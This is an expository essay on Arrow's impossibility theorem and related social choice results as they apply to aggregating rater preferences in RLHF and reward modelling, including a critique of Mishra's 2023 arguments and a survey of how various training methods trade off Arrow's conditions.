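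Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a certain group does and everyone else disagrees. Let the group's members rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The collective ranking puts x above y by our assumption about the group, and y above z by Pareto optimality, so it puts x above z. We have assumed nothing about how the others rank x and z, and by independence only the rankings of that pair matter. The group is therefore decisive for x over z, and similar arguments extend this to every pair.

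Now split a decisive group into two parts:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, y, z |
| Second part of the group | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

Everyone in the group prefers y to z, so the result ranks y above z. If it also ranks x at least as high as y, then x is above z, which only the first part wants. Otherwise y is above x, which only the second part wants. Either way, one part gets its way against everyone else, so that part is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive part until it contains a single person, who is a dictator.

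### Mishra's argument

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF, with raters as the voters and stretches of conversation as the alternatives. Any rule that is transitive, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives gives all the power to one rater. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating all raters equally.

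The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that no rule meets all its conditions. It does not show that several acceptable rules disagree, which is what a lack of uniqueness would mean. Nor does it rule out treating all raters equally, as the Borda count does.

Mishra gives an example of voting rules disagreeing. Thirty per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if we count only first places, but output 1 wins by 55 to 45 if we eliminate output 3 and transfer its votes. (The paper's text swaps the two winners.) Such disagreements are a problem for developers, but we can observe them without Arrow's theorem.

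A second argument uses Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem about individual rights. Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and let at least two people each decide a matter that is private to them. In his example, a prude and a lewd person disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
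| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude and Lewd each decide what they read themselves, nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle.

Mishra infers that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That goes well beyond Sen's theorem, which establishes only that a conflict arises for some combinations of preferences. There is no conflict in Mishra's own example, where two raters rank three statements about a political party in the orders 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Choosing statement 2 respects both unanimity and all the rights the example grants. Sen's conflict arises because each person cares about what the other reads. If users care only about their own answers, a model can give each the answer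 they want without violating unanimity or anyone's rights.

### Larger sets of alternatives and voters

Majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two alternatives. Arrow's impossibility result holds for three alternatives and for any larger number, because a rule that ranks a million responses also ranks any three of them, and the independence condition requires that ranking to depend only on preferences among the three. The proof doesn't require a finite set of alternatives, so the result also holds for an infinite space of responses.

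Arrow's theorem might not apply to a structured space of responses, because people tend to judge similar responses similarly and some combinations of rankings may never occur. Le Breton and Weymark survey decades of work on this question. Much of it relies on **free triples**, sets of three alternatives that each person might rank in any way. Arrow's theorem applies to every free triple, so each one has a dictator. If two free triples share two alternatives, they must have the same dictator, and a chain of overlapping triples can make that person the dictator over the whole space. Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite developed this argument in 1979.

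The theorem holds, for example, if people may have any continuous preferences over a connected region. It also holds in the spatial model with two or more dimensions, where people prefer responses closer to their ideal point, and for lotteries over three or more outcomes if people compare lotteries by expected utility. A trained policy is a lottery over responses, so ranking whole policies doesn't avoid the theorem. Versions of Arrow's other conditions can hold together for lotteries if collective preferences need not be transitive. Maximal lotteries rely on collective preferences of this kind, which can contain cycles but still have a best lottery.

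Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the five conditions are compatible when there are infinitely many voters. The splitting argument may then go on forever without reaching a single person. But Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that this is hardly an improvement. Whenever we split a decisive group, one of the parts is decisive. So if we divide a continuous population into 1,000 equal groups, one of them, with 0.1 per cent of the people, is decisive, and we can make the groups as small as we like.

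The early proofs also did not construct a rule that anyone could use. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete rule, but computing its results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can.

### When preferences are similar enough

Suppose three raters disagree only about how long an answer should be:

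| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Short | Medium | Long |
| Rater 2 | Long | Medium | Short |
| Rater 3 | Medium | Long | Short |

These preferences are **single-peaked**. Each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Medium beats both other lengths by two votes to one, and long beats short. There is no cycle, because a cycle requires each length to be some rater's last choice, and nobody ranks medium last.

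Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a transitive ranking. Majority voting then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. With an even number of voters, the ranking may not be transitive, because two options that each tie with a third need not tie with each other. Hervé Moulin makes the number odd again by adding a "phantom" voter whose single-peaked ranking is fixed in advance.

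Answers differ in much more than length. For reward models, assuming linear utilities does not restrict preferences enough to avoid Arrow's theorem if raters can give features positive or negative weights. With just two features, any three responses that don't lie on a line form a free triple, meaning that raters could rank them in any order. Le Breton and Weymark report that the theorem still holds if everyone wants more of every feature, provided there are at least three features.

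Arrow's impossibility result does not hold when responses have only two features and every rater wants more of both. Suppose raters agree that helpfulness and harmlessness are good but disagree about their relative importance. A rater who gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w prefers a response with features (3, 0) to one with features (0, 2) when w is above 0.4. Raters with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 prefer the first response by two votes to one, and the median rater agrees with the majority. This is true for every pair of responses, so ranking them by the median weight satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Adding honesty as a third feature brings the impossibility back.

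Such exceptions are topologically rare. *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains* (Redekop, 1991) shows that when preferences are continuous and people want more of every good, any set of preference profiles that escapes the theorem must be "nowhere dense" among all such profiles, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper.

A rule that violates a condition for some profiles can still work well for others. In the colour example, the majority verdicts form a ranking, so deciding each pair by majority works. But developers have to choose a rule before they know people's preferences, as in Arrow's framework. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often majority preferences form cycles, which nobody seems to have measured.

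### Leaving some pairs unranked

The splitting argument assumes that the result ranks x either below y or at least level with it. If the result can leave pairs unranked, the argument fails. For example, a rule could put x above y exactly when all raters prefer x. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality and independence and has no dictator, but any single rater can keep a pair unranked by disagreeing with the others.

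John Weymark proved in 1984 that if the collective ranking is transitive but may be incomplete, Arrow's other conditions imply an **oligarchy**. This is a group whose unanimous preferences the rule follows, and each of whose members can stop the rule from ranking against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result by Allan Gibbard for complete rankings in which strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. Maria Silvia Pini and colleagues later allowed individual rankings to be incomplete as well, and found that under some further conditions at least one person must have a veto.

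These results concern people who have no preference between two responses. A rater who was never asked about a pair may still have one.

A standard reward model can't leave pairs unranked, because any two scores are comparable. A developer could give every rater a veto, but large groups of raters almost never all agree. An oligarchy of a few written principles would be more practical, because a few principles rank a pair the same way much more often.

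A developer might also want only the best response, not a full ranking. The version of Arrow's theorem for choices requires choices from different sets to be consistent. For example, if red wins against blue and green, it must still win when green is removed. A developer who always chooses from one fixed set can ignore this requirement, and the Borda count then meets the remaining conditions.

The difficulty returns in best-of-n sampling, where the model generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. The set of options changes each time. If the developer computes Borda scores once for all possible responses, the choice between red and blue depends on what people think of green even when green isn't an option. If the developer recomputes the scores for each set, the choices can be inconsistent. Le Breton and Weymark find that in economic settings the results for choices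 are more mixed than the results for rankings, and that Arrow's conditions for choices are compatible in several cases.

### Two axioms with the same name

Reward fitting violates independence because it ranks options as the Borda count does. In the colour example from the first section, blue overtakes red if the two red supporters move green to last place, even though no one has changed their preference between red and blue.

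Arrow's theorem and the Bradley-Terry model assume different axioms that are both called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Under the Bradley-Terry axiom, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever other options are available.

| | Arrow's axiom | Luce's axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A rule that combines rankings | Probabilities of choosing each option |
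| What changes | People's views of other alternatives | The set of options on offer |
| What must stay the same | The collective ranking of a and b | The odds of choosing a over b |
| Bradley-Terry training | Can violate it | Assumes it |

Suppose half of all users prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, and the model then produces a paraphrase of B. Under Luce's axiom, A and B must remain equally likely to be chosen. If the two versions of B are also equally popular, each of the three answers gets a third of the choices. But A's supporters would probably stay with A, and B's supporters would split between the two versions.

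In pairwise data, Luce's axiom means that odds multiply. If a beats b by 2 to 1 and b beats c by 2 to 1, then a must beat c by 4 to 1. When a population's win rates follow this pattern exactly, the fitted lead of a over b depends only on how people compare a with b, so reward fitting satisfies Arrow's axiom too. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model is correct therefore restricts preferences, much like assuming they are single-peaked. When people disagree in ways the model can't represent, training still assumes Luce's axiom but no longer satisfies Arrow's.

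Arrow contributed to the confusion himself. To motivate his axiom, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that preferences for the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the others. But this example changes the set of candidates while preferences stay the same, whereas the axiom, according to the encyclopedia, concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of candidates.

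Philosophers also disagree about whether the axiom is desirable. Iain McLean defends it because rules that violate it are open to strategic voting, as when blue's supporters lied about red and green. Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes relevant information. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, the axiom would require ranking Bush and Gore without considering what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot.

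Arrow's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives is especially hard to satisfy in preference training. A reward model has to rank pairs that nobody compared, and it can only do so by using labels on other pairs. Unless those labels determine exactly how people would have judged the missing pair, the model's ranking of it depends on judgments that the axiom excludes.

### Do reward scores measure utility?

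Arrow's rules receive only rankings. Sen extended the framework in 1970 to include numerical utilities, and found that numbers alone don't help. Suppose one person values x at 1 and y at 0, and another values x at 0 and y at 3. The total favours y. If we measure the second person's utility in units ten times as large, the 3 becomes 0.3 and the total favours x. When nothing fixes the units, a rule can't use them, and the impossibility returns. The escape requires comparing different people's utilities:

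| What we can compare | Rule that becomes available |
|---|---|
| Nothing between people | None that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions |
| Who is worse off | Maximise the utility of the worst-off person, as in John Rawls's difference principle |
| Who gains more from a change | Maximise total utility |

A reward model doesn't provide such utilities, because it gives each response one score for the whole group. As an earlier section showed, a win rate can reflect either how many people prefer a response or how strongly they prefer it. Fitting a separate reward model for each rater comes closer, but the scale of each model's scores depends on how consistently that rater chooses. Suppose two raters have equal amounts at stake, but one picks their preferred response 95 per cent of the time and the other only 60 per cent. The fitted score gaps between the two responses are 2.94 for the first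 rater and 0.41 for the second, so adding the raters' scores gives the more consistent rater about seven times as much influence.

Developers therefore have to assume comparability. Gölz and colleagues cap everyone's utility at 1 and give all raters the same reliability, while Ge and colleagues give every voter's weights the same length. These assumptions may be reasonable, but developers can't confirm them from the labels.

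Developers can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by collecting grades. If an odd number of raters grade each response from "terrible" to "excellent", the developer can rank responses by their median grade. The median for one response depends only on that response's grades, so independence holds, and so do Arrow's other conditions when we restate them for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. However, raters must mean the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", a similar impossibility theorem applies. Pairwise labels lack the information this method needs, but datasets in which several people score each response, such as HelpSteer2, contain it.

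### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding up utilities in 1955. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

These assumptions imply that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. The third assumption implies that the social value of a lottery depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their lists, and by the second assumption it must also average their social values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. If society also follows unanimous strict preferences, we can choose the weights so that none is negative.

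This fits AI training well, since a policy is a lottery and its average reward is an expected utility. That average always agrees with unanimous preferences between policies only if the reward is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. The fitted reward that penalised both helpfulness and harmlessness in an earlier section was not a sum with non-negative weights, so it could go against a unanimous preference.

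Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it applies to one set of preferences at a time and has no independence condition linking different sets. It also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and counting everyone equally still requires a common scale for comparing people's preferences.

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption. Suppose a model can favour one of two groups, and society considers the two outcomes equally good. Under this assumption, society must be indifferent between always favouring the first group and tossing a coin to choose between them, although the coin gives both groups a chance. Anyone who supports proportional mixtures of answers because they are fair must therefore reject the assumption.

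### Impossibility or trade-off?

People drew opposite lessons from Arrow's theorem long before language models existed. William Riker argued in 1982 that the theorem makes the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent, while others reply that nobody can reasonably demand all of its conditions at once. Mishra's conclusion about RLHF resembles Riker's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* is more cautious and calls such theorems "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for alignment, but useful as warnings.

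The methods in earlier sections each give up something different:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels | Independence |
| Copeland rule, or training on majority labels | Independence |
| Majority vote on each pair | A transitive result |
| Maximal lottery | A transitive comparison of lotteries |
| Median weight on two desirable features | Unrestricted preferences |
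| Requiring all principles to agree | A complete ranking |
| Average utility | The restriction to rankings |
| One person ranks all responses to a prompt | Non-dictatorship, for that prompt |

Arrow's theorem would rule out fair training only if fairness required every one of the theorem's conditions. Fairness plausibly requires non-dictatorship and Pareto optimality. It is much less plausible that it requires independence, which a reward model can hardly satisfy while also generalising to new responses. Giving up independence still has drawbacks, since near-duplicates and strategic labels can then change the outcome, but these drawbacks vary between methods and developers can try to reduce them.

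Mishra's main practical proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. Mishra proposes that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes how they built and tested a model. Two developers using different rules could train on the same five voters and get one model that answers red and another that answers blue. Without such a statement, an auditor could not tell whether the difference came from the voters or the rule.
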